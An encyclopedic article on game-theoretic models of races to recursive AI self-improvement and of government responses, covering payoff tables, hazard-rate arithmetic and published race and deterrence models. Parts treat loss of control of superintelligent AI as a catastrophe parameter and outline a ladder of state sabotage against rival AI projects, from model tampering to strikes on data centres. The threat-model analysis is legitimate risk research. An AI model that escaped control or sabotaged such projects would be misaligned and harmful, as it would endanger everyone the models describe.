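# Game-theoretic models of government response to rapid recursive AI self-improvement

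## Self-improving AI, rival developers and late governments: the background

Game-theoretic models of government response to recursive self-improvement (RSI) use equations or simulated play to describe what happens if AI systems begin to improve AI quickly while companies and states compete and governments act late, weakly or separately. In RSI, AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. In an intelligence explosion, each round comes faster than the last, so capability rises very steeply. The models range from a table with four outcomes to computer programs and exercises in which people play ministers and company heads.

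### From Good's argument to 2026

The argument that AI could rapidly improve itself dates back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought this would more likely than not happen in the twentieth century, but it did not. He also wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

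The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge later extended the argument to governments. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he held that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He wrote that each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only let someone else make the advance first. This is a game-theoretic claim, though Vinge gave no payoff table. It holds if states decide separately and cannot check on one another, but it is much weaker if they can.

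How much automation counts as RSI is still unsettled. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for everything from AI that helps human researchers a little to AI that does all the work, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, recalls a workshop in October 2026 where participants tried to list the conditions under which RSI would be acceptable. Their conditions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to stopping an AI from sending out space probes, a range Conitzer attributes to their having different events in mind. Anyone drafting a law or treaty would face the same difficulty, because the text has to state what is forbidden.

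Speed matters because not all the work that keeps AI safe accelerates along with AI. According to Ord, RSI could outpace safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. Bigger jumps between releases would also remove the chance to learn from the milder harms of intermediate systems. And with faster progress, a rival only a few months behind the leader would be much further behind in capability, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

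Faster AI progress matters to a government because of its response lag, the time between a warning sign and the moment its measure takes effect. Much of that lag comes from procedure. More intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates", according to *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The essay also reports that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. If the current trend continues, a government that needs a year to act will face systems that can handle tasks eight times as long as they could when the warning sign appeared. On the older trend, the tasks would be a little over three times as long.

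The question became practical in 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company was merging in May. Anthropic also reported that AI led about 26 percent of its research and development work by September, according to *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026). Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) had not arrived, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

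### Players, payoffs and two small games

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field as the study of how rational players' choices combine to produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* formally defines a game by its players, the strategies open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. It can represent money, guilt or the satisfaction of having won, so it can also represent a state's dread of a rival's lead.

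An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. A dominant strategy is a player's best choice whatever the others do. When every player has one, the outcome is easy to predict, but it can still be bad for all of them.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a story in which police hold two bank robbers in separate cells and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. The payoffs below come from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001), and the first number in each pair is the row player's.

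| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Confess** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other robber stays silent, confessing yields 4 and silence yields 3. If the other confesses, confessing yields 2 and silence yields 1. Confessing is therefore the dominant strategy, so both confess and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying silent. Trust does not help, because a robber who was certain the other would stay silent would still do better by confessing.

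The Stag Hunt is purely a problem of trust. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither strategy is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p expects a payoff of 4p from the stag and 3 from the hare, so hunting stag is better only if p is above 75 percent. Skyrms points out that a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either will hunt hare, although both would prefer the stag. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. If a hunt needs three other people and a hunter is 90 percent sure of each of them independently, the chance that all three turn up is about 73 percent, which is below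 the threshold, so the hunter still chooses the hare.

For AI, staying silent and hunting stag correspond to restraint, while confessing and hunting hare correspond to racing, or developing at full speed. It is disputed which of the two games describes the real situation, and Anthropic's essay includes preferences from both. It describes an enormous incentive to defect quietly from a pause, because whoever continues could inherit the lead. This is the robber's temptation. It also says Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at the frontier (the capability of the most advanced AI system that any developer has) verifiably did the same, which is how a stag hunter reasons. The difference depends largely on verification, because a developer that can cheat unseen is tempted to do so but may not be if cheating would end its partners' restraint.

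In Conitzer's model, companies or countries choose whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI). The choice can be a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, depending on how much damage the players expect from RSI and whether two RSI efforts are more dangerous than one.

Repetition can also turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Skyrms takes the robbers' payoffs and supposes that after each round there is a 60 percent chance of another. A player can now cooperate until the other defects, and defect from then on. Two players who do this expect 7.5 each over the whole game, while a player who always defects against one of them expects 7. Lasting cooperation therefore becomes an equilibrium, though constant defection by both players remains one too. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. An intelligence explosion might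 remove that chance if the winner of one round is out of the other's reach in the next.

People do not always play the equilibrium, so predictions from any such table need care. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, a centre of military research, had two colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times in a row, and the players did not defect every time. The mathematician John Nash, who commented on a draft of the report, replied that the result did not settle what would be rational in a game played once.

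### Hazard rates and simulation

A simple payoff table doesn't show when events happen. To model danger over time, modellers use a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Engineers use the same quantity for machine parts. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, compares it to a speedometer, which shows the speed at one instant and may change a moment later.

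If the rate stays constant at λ, the chance of surviving for a time t is e^(−λt). At 10 percent a year for ten years, that is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. (Ten separate years with a 10 percent chance of disaster in each would leave 35 percent, because a continuous rate of 10 percent amounts to a 9.5 percent chance over a full year.) If the rate changes, λt is replaced by the rate's accumulated total. Suppose a government measure can cut the rate from 10 percent a year to 1 percent. The chance of surviving the decade is 76 percent if the measure takes effect after two years, and 53 percent if it takes effect after six.

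Such results are only as reliable as the hazard rate they are based on. For machine parts, that rate can be estimated from observed failures. NIST explains that the precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures, so a test in which five out of ten parts fail is more informative than one in which two out of a thousand do. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe of this kind, so any hazard rate for one is a judgement.

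Unlike a game solved on paper, a simulation can follow players as they move from one equilibrium towards another. Skyrms complains that the usual theory of rational choice does not explain this change. Skyrms and Robin Pemantle modelled a small group of stag hunters and hare hunters who learned from experience whom to approach and occasionally imitated the most successful member. When they changed partners quickly relative to how often they imitated, stag hunters found one another and prospered, and the rest slowly copied them. When partners were drawn at random throughout, the group most likely ended up hunting hare. The payoffs were the same in both cases, and only the speed of changing partners relative to imitation differed. Much of the argument about governments and recursive self-improvement also concerns relative speeds of this sort.

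Modellers can also use simulation when the inputs are unknown. In a Monte Carlo simulation, they run a model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges, then count the outcomes. For example, if a hazard rate could lie anywhere from 1 to 20 percent a year, with all values equally likely, about 40 percent of ten-year runs would end without disaster. A single calculation with the average rate of 10.5 percent gives 35 percent. The 40 percent figure still depends on the range the modeller chose.

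### What the models have in common

Nearly everything in these models belongs to one of four parts, though few models have all four. The first is a rule for capability growth, which sets, among other things, how strongly each gain in capability speeds up the next. The second is a rule for risk, either a hazard rate that changes with capability and safety work or a single amount of expected damage. The third is the players' payoffs, which represent their incentives and often depend on the follower lag, the time by which the second-placed developer or state trails the first. The fourth is what a government can do and when, described by its response lag and its enforcement strength, which is the share of development speed that its measure removes, from 0 for no effect to 1 for a full halt.

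A model's omissions limit the questions it can be used to answer. Ord models growth and deliberately sets aside risks and responses. Conitzer models risk and incentives but leaves out growth over time and any regulator. A legislature could not use either model to judge whether a law that takes effect in two years would come too late, but neither was designed for that purpose.

Governments have two roles in this literature. A government competing with other states is a player with its own payoffs, and it chooses between racing and restraint. A government regulating its own companies changes the game they play. Ord lists some ways to do this: monitoring, requirements for human control, limits on how much capability may rise in a month, enforced pauses at set levels, and bans on certain approaches to RSI.

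A real government has both roles at once, and the two small games show why this matters. In the robbers' table, a fine of more than 1 for confessing makes silence dominant. If both robbers face the fine, both stay silent and get 3. If only one faces it, he stays silent and gets 1, while the other confesses and gets 4. A state that restrains only its own developers is in the fined robber's position if its contest with its rival is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Anthropic has the same worry about a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up. In the Stag Hunt, however, a one-sided rule can lead both players to cooperate. A fine of more than 3 for hunting hare commits one hunter to the stag, and if the other knows about the fine and believes it will be enforced, he does better by joining the hunt, because he gets 4 instead of 3.

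## One-off games between developers

In a one-off game, each developer chooses once, without seeing its rivals' choices. Formal modelling of AI races began with a game of this kind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to move faster by giving up safety.

### Giving up safety for speed

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to every team. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as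 bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The reduction also raises the probability of disaster by ε if the team wins. Each of n equal teams wins with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or stay at full safety if that number is above 1.

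With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions. Five teams settle at s = 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster, and halving the enmity would cut that to 20 percent. A higher µ also helps, because skill then decides more of the race and skimping buys less. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when teams know more (again with µ = 2 and e = 1):

| Whose capability a team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
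|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the chance of disaster, but they lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. At µ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

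Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous when the race is close. If every capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader with a rival just behind it takes almost no precautions. Taken literally, this means a government should keep developers' progress secret from one another. But Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

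The result also depends on the assumption that the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies a similar model to states and lets luck affect who wins. In this model, publishing capabilities leads rivals to compete less if they find they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they find they are close. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead almost guarantees victory. RSI could make a race decisive, since it turns a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. On this reasoning, a government's case for having developers disclose their progress is stronger before an intelligence explosion than during one.

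Whether more developers mean more danger depends on which of them can cause a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that the least restrained technology sets the risk for everyone, whoever wins. A developer that is more careful than the most reckless one then reduces its own chance of winning without making anybody safer, so in equilibrium all developers choose the same level of restraint. That level depends only on the developer that most wants to win, so a government cannot change it by changing the stakes for the others.

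In Polborn's model, the risk of catastrophe is highest with two competitors. With more rivals, a developer that loosens its safety standards slightly is less likely to win as a result, but a catastrophe would be just as bad for it. Suppose the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, risk rises in proportion to how loose the standards are, and a small lead helps only moderately. In the best equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is then nearly 7 percent with two developers and under 5 percent with five. If the exponent that determines how much small leads matter is ten times as large, the chance with two developers is 42 percent. Total recklessness is always an equilibrium too, so even here a government would have to influence what developers expect of each other.

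### A button that starts RSI

Conitzer leaves out degrees of safety and gives each of two players a button that starts RSI. Pressing it brings a benefit of 1 to the player who presses and none to the other. Each RSI process does expected damage r to each player, so if both press and the risks add up, each suffers expected damage of 2r. The table shows one player's payoffs, and the game is symmetric.

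| | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r = 1/4, risks add up** | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| **r = 3/4, risks add up** | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| **r = 3/2, risks add up** | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| **r = 3/2, risks do not add up** | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

At r = 1/4, each player does better by starting whatever the rival does, and both end up better off than if neither had started. A government that wanted to stop them would have to show that they had misjudged the risk or that other people would be harmed. At r = 3/4, starting is still dominant, but both players get −1/2 when they could have had 0. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the remedy is to change the payoffs. At r = 3/2, if risks add up, starting does a player more harm than good, so neither starts. A government then only needs to make sure that developers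 know how large r is.

The bottom row of the table assumes that a second RSI process adds no danger, for example because RSI either always ends humanity or never does. The game then has two equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt. Conitzer illustrates this with two tenants who like candles and share a duplex that may have been built from extremely flammable materials. If it was, one candle on either side will burn down the whole house. A tenant living there alone would never light one, but a tenant whose neighbour is already lighting candles faces the same risk of fire either way and may as well enjoy some too.

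Conitzer finds it crazy that anyone would end up in the equilibrium with candles, and his best explanation is habit. The tenants used to light tiny, harmless candles. Then the shops had only large ones, and each tenant still expected the other to light one. AI developers might drift into RSI in the same way, because everyone has always pushed ahead with whatever came next. A government facing this game has to change what developers expect of each other. One way is to define a red line, which Conitzer says could turn a gradual slide into a sharp decision.

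### When the risks partly add up

Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies between his two extremes, but he does not work it out. The following extension is not in his article. Let two RSI processes together do damage (1 + k)r, where k ranges from 0 (the second adds no damage) to 1 (the second adds as much as the first).

If the rival holds back, starting yields 1 − r and holding back yields 0, so a developer starts when r is below 1. If the rival starts, joining in yields 1 − (1 + k)r and holding back yields −r. The difference is 1 − kr, so a developer joins in when r is below 1/k. Finally, both would rather that neither started when 1 − (1 + k)r is negative, which means r above 1/(1 + k). Putting these together gives four ranges of r:

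| | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both start and both gain** | below 1 | below 0.67 | below 0.5 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | never | 0.67 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| **Two equilibria** | above 1 | 1 to 2 | never |
| **Restraint is dominant** | never | above 2 | above 1 |

The outer columns reproduce Conitzer's four games. The middle column contains every kind of game, so two people who agree about k can still disagree about which game the developers are playing because they have different views of r.

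In the Prisoner's Dilemma range, a penalty for starting ensures restraint on its own only if it is large enough. When k = 0.5 and r = 0.8, starting gains a developer 0.2 if its rival holds back and 0.6 if its rival starts. A penalty of more than 0.6 on both developers makes restraint dominant. A penalty of 0.4 only turns the dilemma into a Stag Hunt, so the government must also persuade each developer that the other will comply.

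When there are two equilibria, a developer's decision depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to start. At r = 1.5, a developer starts if it puts that chance above one third when k = 0, or above two thirds when k = 0.5. Inspections that let each developer see the other holding back could therefore keep both from starting without any fine.

Better evidence of danger doesn't always make restraint the dominant strategy. If k is 0.5, convincing developers that r is above 2 is enough. If k is 0, no value of r is enough, because once the rival has started, the damage is the same whether or not the other developer starts too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between states in which the damage cancels out in the same way.

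A low k is plausible if developers build similar systems, because a flaw in one system is then probably present in the others. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike. This supports the point only indirectly, because their model is about when firms deploy AI, and the race in it comes from first-mover advantages. The model can also produce the opposite failure, in which firms wait too long to deploy so that they can learn from a rival's experiments.

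Conitzer also sets the harm from a rival's success at zero, apart from the shared damage. Suppose instead that a rival's success harms a developer by L. The developer suffers that loss whatever it does, so its best choices stay the same. But both players now prefer joint restraint from r = (1 − L)/(1 + k) upwards, so the Prisoner's Dilemma arises over a wider range of r, and appears even at k = 0.

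The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a version of this game in which only the first superintelligent AI matters and each side has an even chance of winning if both build. The game changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe. The threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a developer cannot lose to a rival that has paused. But the worse losing would be, the worse it is to pause alone, so a developer that dreads losing needs stronger assurance that the other side has stopped.

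### Racing at a loss

Real developers face more than a yes-or-no choice. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of being first, and investing in safety lowers the risk of "doom". When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed, AGI arrives sooner, and doom is more likely once it arrives.

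If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all race, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Polborn is an author of both this model and the one in which extra competitors reduce recklessness. In the earlier model, every developer enters a product in the contest, and the least restrained product determines the danger for all. In the later one, firms race to be first and gain speed by using resources that could have gone to safety. A government would need to know which model is closer to the real race before it merged developers or broke them up.

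The effect of limiting resources such as computing power depends on the same critical number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also reduce the risk of doom, because each firm can then put more into both speed and safety, so a cap on computing power could increase the risk. With many firms, extra resources raise the risk. Other measures change what firms expect of one another. A firm that credibly commits to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down, and a cautious public AI project can have a similar effect.

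The model also explains why a firm might race while asking for regulation, since a common rule would remove the pressure to keep up. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported such an appeal in September. A few days later, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin) warned that the companies' competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. These appeals do not show whether the companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, because joint restraint beats joint racing in both games and a developer in either would ask for a common rule.

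Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated the effect such a rule could have. Three labs each choose, once, what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgements taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

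In Gan's model, labs race partly because each bears only some of the danger that its speed creates, and partly because speed improves its odds of winning the commercial prize. Gan attributes 65 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk to the contest for the prize, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. Gan did not observe the strength of that contest, but set it so that labs would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. This method attributes to the contest whatever the other motives cannot explain. If the race takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces that choice, so the calculation fails for the fastest forms of RSI.

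Gan's model distinguishes government rules about safety from rules about speed. In the model, requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent, a much smaller reduction than the common rule achieves. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Such commitments would not slow the race in Gan's model, because each lab would still gain as much from speed. One lab slowing down alone also has little effect, because its rivals slow down only partly in response.

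Gan also finds that openness can end the race. The apparent conflict with *Racing to the Precipice* arises because the two models assume different kinds of openness. Teams in the older model learn only how far along their rivals are, while every lab in Gan's immediately publishes its discoveries. No lab can then get ahead, so all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. Real labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

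## One-off games between governments

A common rule like the one in Gan's model needs a government to enforce it, and governments compete with one another too. Unlike a company, a government can halt every developer on its territory at once and attack a rival's data centres.

### Race or pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually every economically relevant domain. The model builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, but its states choose between two policies instead of picking a point on a safety scale, and a catastrophe can be far worse than losing the race. It has five inputs:

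- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the front-runner is ahead, starting from 0 for equal rivals.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- **Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C):** the harm to each state, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- **Uncertainty (σ):** how much luck affects who wins.
- **Safety level (s):** the chance that the winner keeps its AI under control, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

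The 15 percent risk from racing is a judgement based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale.

If both states choose the same policy, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50 percent for equal rivals. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. At σ = 0.1, racing while an equal rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. If no catastrophe occurs, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. If one does, both states get −C.

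Comparing these payoffs produces two thresholds for each state. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both choose the same policy. A state joins a rival's pause if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

and it pauses even while its rival races if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1.

For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the lower threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6, and the upper threshold is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9. If C is below 1.6, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and both states race. If C is above 8.9, both pause. In between, the game is a Stag Hunt, and the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 79 percent likely to pause. At C = 4, the required probability falls to 31 percent.

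The formulas give these thresholds for equal rivals under other assumptions:

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 53 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

More uncertainty favours restraint because it reduces how much racing improves a state's odds. At σ = 0.2, racing against an equal rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning only to 68 percent. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, one state always wins and σ sets only how much the winner depends on luck, although they describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. If RSI makes small leads decisive, it corresponds to a low σ and a W close to 1, the conditions in which states need trust over the widest range of C.

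### When one state is ahead

Roussel and colleagues name four situations. The table below applies their formulas, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, to two equal rivals and to a pair in which the front-runner would win 88 percent of the time if both states chose the same policy (Δ = 0.2).

| Situation | Stable outcome | Equal rivals | Clear front-runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
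| **Trust** | Joint pause or joint race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| **Subversion** | Front-runner pauses, laggard races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

In Subversion, the laggard gambles by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The front-runner still pauses because it has a 62 percent chance of winning safely. With a clear lead, both states are also certain to show restraint at a much lower C, because the front-runner pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard has to decide only whether racing is worth the risk.

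A government that is behind may still refuse an agreement that preserves the gap. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on pacing (holding capability to what safety work can support) that leaves it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

With the clear front-runner above and C = 2, the laggard gains about 0.09 by racing, so a threatened penalty worth about 9 percent of a safe win would deter it. The front-runner could instead promise to share the benefits. If the laggard believed the promise and W fell from 1 to 0.65 as a result, the laggard would pause without any penalty.

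### A pause that still produces a winner

When both states pause in this model, one of them still wins the race, and does so safely. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.5 to each of two equal rivals with W = 1. It resembles slow, perfectly safe development more than a moratorium in which nobody builds superintelligence.

This feature also explains why a state might pause alone. Among equal rivals at σ = 0.1, a state that pauses while the other races still wins 18 percent of the time, in which case its AI is safe. The chance of catastrophe therefore falls from 15 to about 12 percent. This reduction is the only benefit of pausing alone, and it outweighs the lost chance of winning only if C is very large.

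Suppose instead, in a variation not in the paper, that a pausing state cannot win. If one state races, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent whether or not the other does. Pausing alone then gives up a share of the prize without making anyone safer, so it is never the better choice, however large C is. Conitzer's candle-lighting tenants face the same problem.

A joint moratorium can still be an equilibrium. If a world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each state, neither breaks the moratorium as long as C is above 2.3. If that world is worth 0, C must be above 5.7. But Safe Harmony no longer exists, so fear of catastrophe alone cannot guarantee a true moratorium. Each state also needs assurance that the other will comply.

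### RAND's Prisoner's Dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a simpler model at RAND that has this property from the start. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, even if the slower country comes first.

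A country that accelerates while its rival stays at baseline gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) at a cost of c. If the gain is larger than the cost, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the cost is larger, the game has two equilibria: both at baseline or both accelerating. For example, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. At c = 1, both countries accelerate and get 5 each, though each would get 6 if both stayed at baseline. At c = 3, both staying at baseline is also an equilibrium.

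The payoffs also imply that a country should stay at baseline if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. In the example, this threshold is 53 percent at c = 3 and 16 percent at c = 10. It never reaches zero, so restraint is not dominant at any level of danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

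They also let the countries earn returns on ordinary AI before AGI arrives. Even where the one-off game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, countries can then keep to the baseline if it brings better returns in the meantime. The sooner AGI is likely, the larger this advantage must be to restrain them. At c = 1, accelerating has a net gain of 0.6. If each round has a 10 percent chance of producing AGI, the baseline must bring in at least 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, it must bring in at least 0.6 more.

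### What a lead is worth

These games take the winner's advantage as given. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, another RAND report, asks when an early lead in AGI would last. Its model contains two economies, a leader and a follower, but they make no strategic choices. Equations track the gaps between them in technology, in the use of AI across the economy (deployment) and in hardware:

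- The technology gap changes at a rate λx × (technology gap) + β × (deployment gap), where β measures how much a country learns from using AI.
- The deployment gap changes at a rate ρ × (technology gap) + λz × (deployment gap), minus a brake that applies when deployment runs ahead of hardware.
- The hardware gap grows as the leader invests its extra income, and otherwise shrinks.

If λx is negative, the follower catches up by imitation. If it is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, as in an intelligence explosion. Even without an intelligence explosion, a lead grows when hardware is plentiful if βρ is greater than λx × λz. For example, if the forces closing the gap are λx = −0.15 and λz = −0.2, their product is 0.03. The lead then grows if β and ρ are both 0.2, since their product is 0.04.

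Sytsma ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 4,000 runs of 20 years each, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The lead faded in about 21 percent of runs. In 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, and in the remaining 28 percent the gap grew more slowly. A longer head start made the 100-fold gap more common. When investment responded quickly, that gap occurred in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent with a two-year one.

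The 51 percent figure depends heavily on the range of inputs. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of all runs had a positive λx, meaning they assumed self-reinforcing technology. Roughly 78 percent of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others, so they made up 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached it. The top of the range also depends on assumptions, including that the follower cannot obtain a quarter of the speed-up from automated research.

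The simulation is more informative about when a follower should act. In the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap, Sytsma let the follower intervene once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong policy of denial, which slows both the leader's research and its hardware expansion, prevented the gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of cases with one. Acting earlier raised the 12 percent to about 25 percent.

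Sytsma's model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it, so the model can inform estimates of W but not of C. If the model's timing result is right, a follower that expects an intelligence explosion has a strong reason to disrupt the leader's project early.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the prospect of sabotage would deter any state from trying to dominate through AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals because it could lose control of its AI, which would put everyone at risk, or keep control and dominate them. Rivals that saw it getting close would therefore sabotage its project, and knowing this, no state would start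 one.

A state can escalate its attacks on a rival's AI project from espionage to covert sabotage, such as tampering with a model during training, and then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next steps are missile strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

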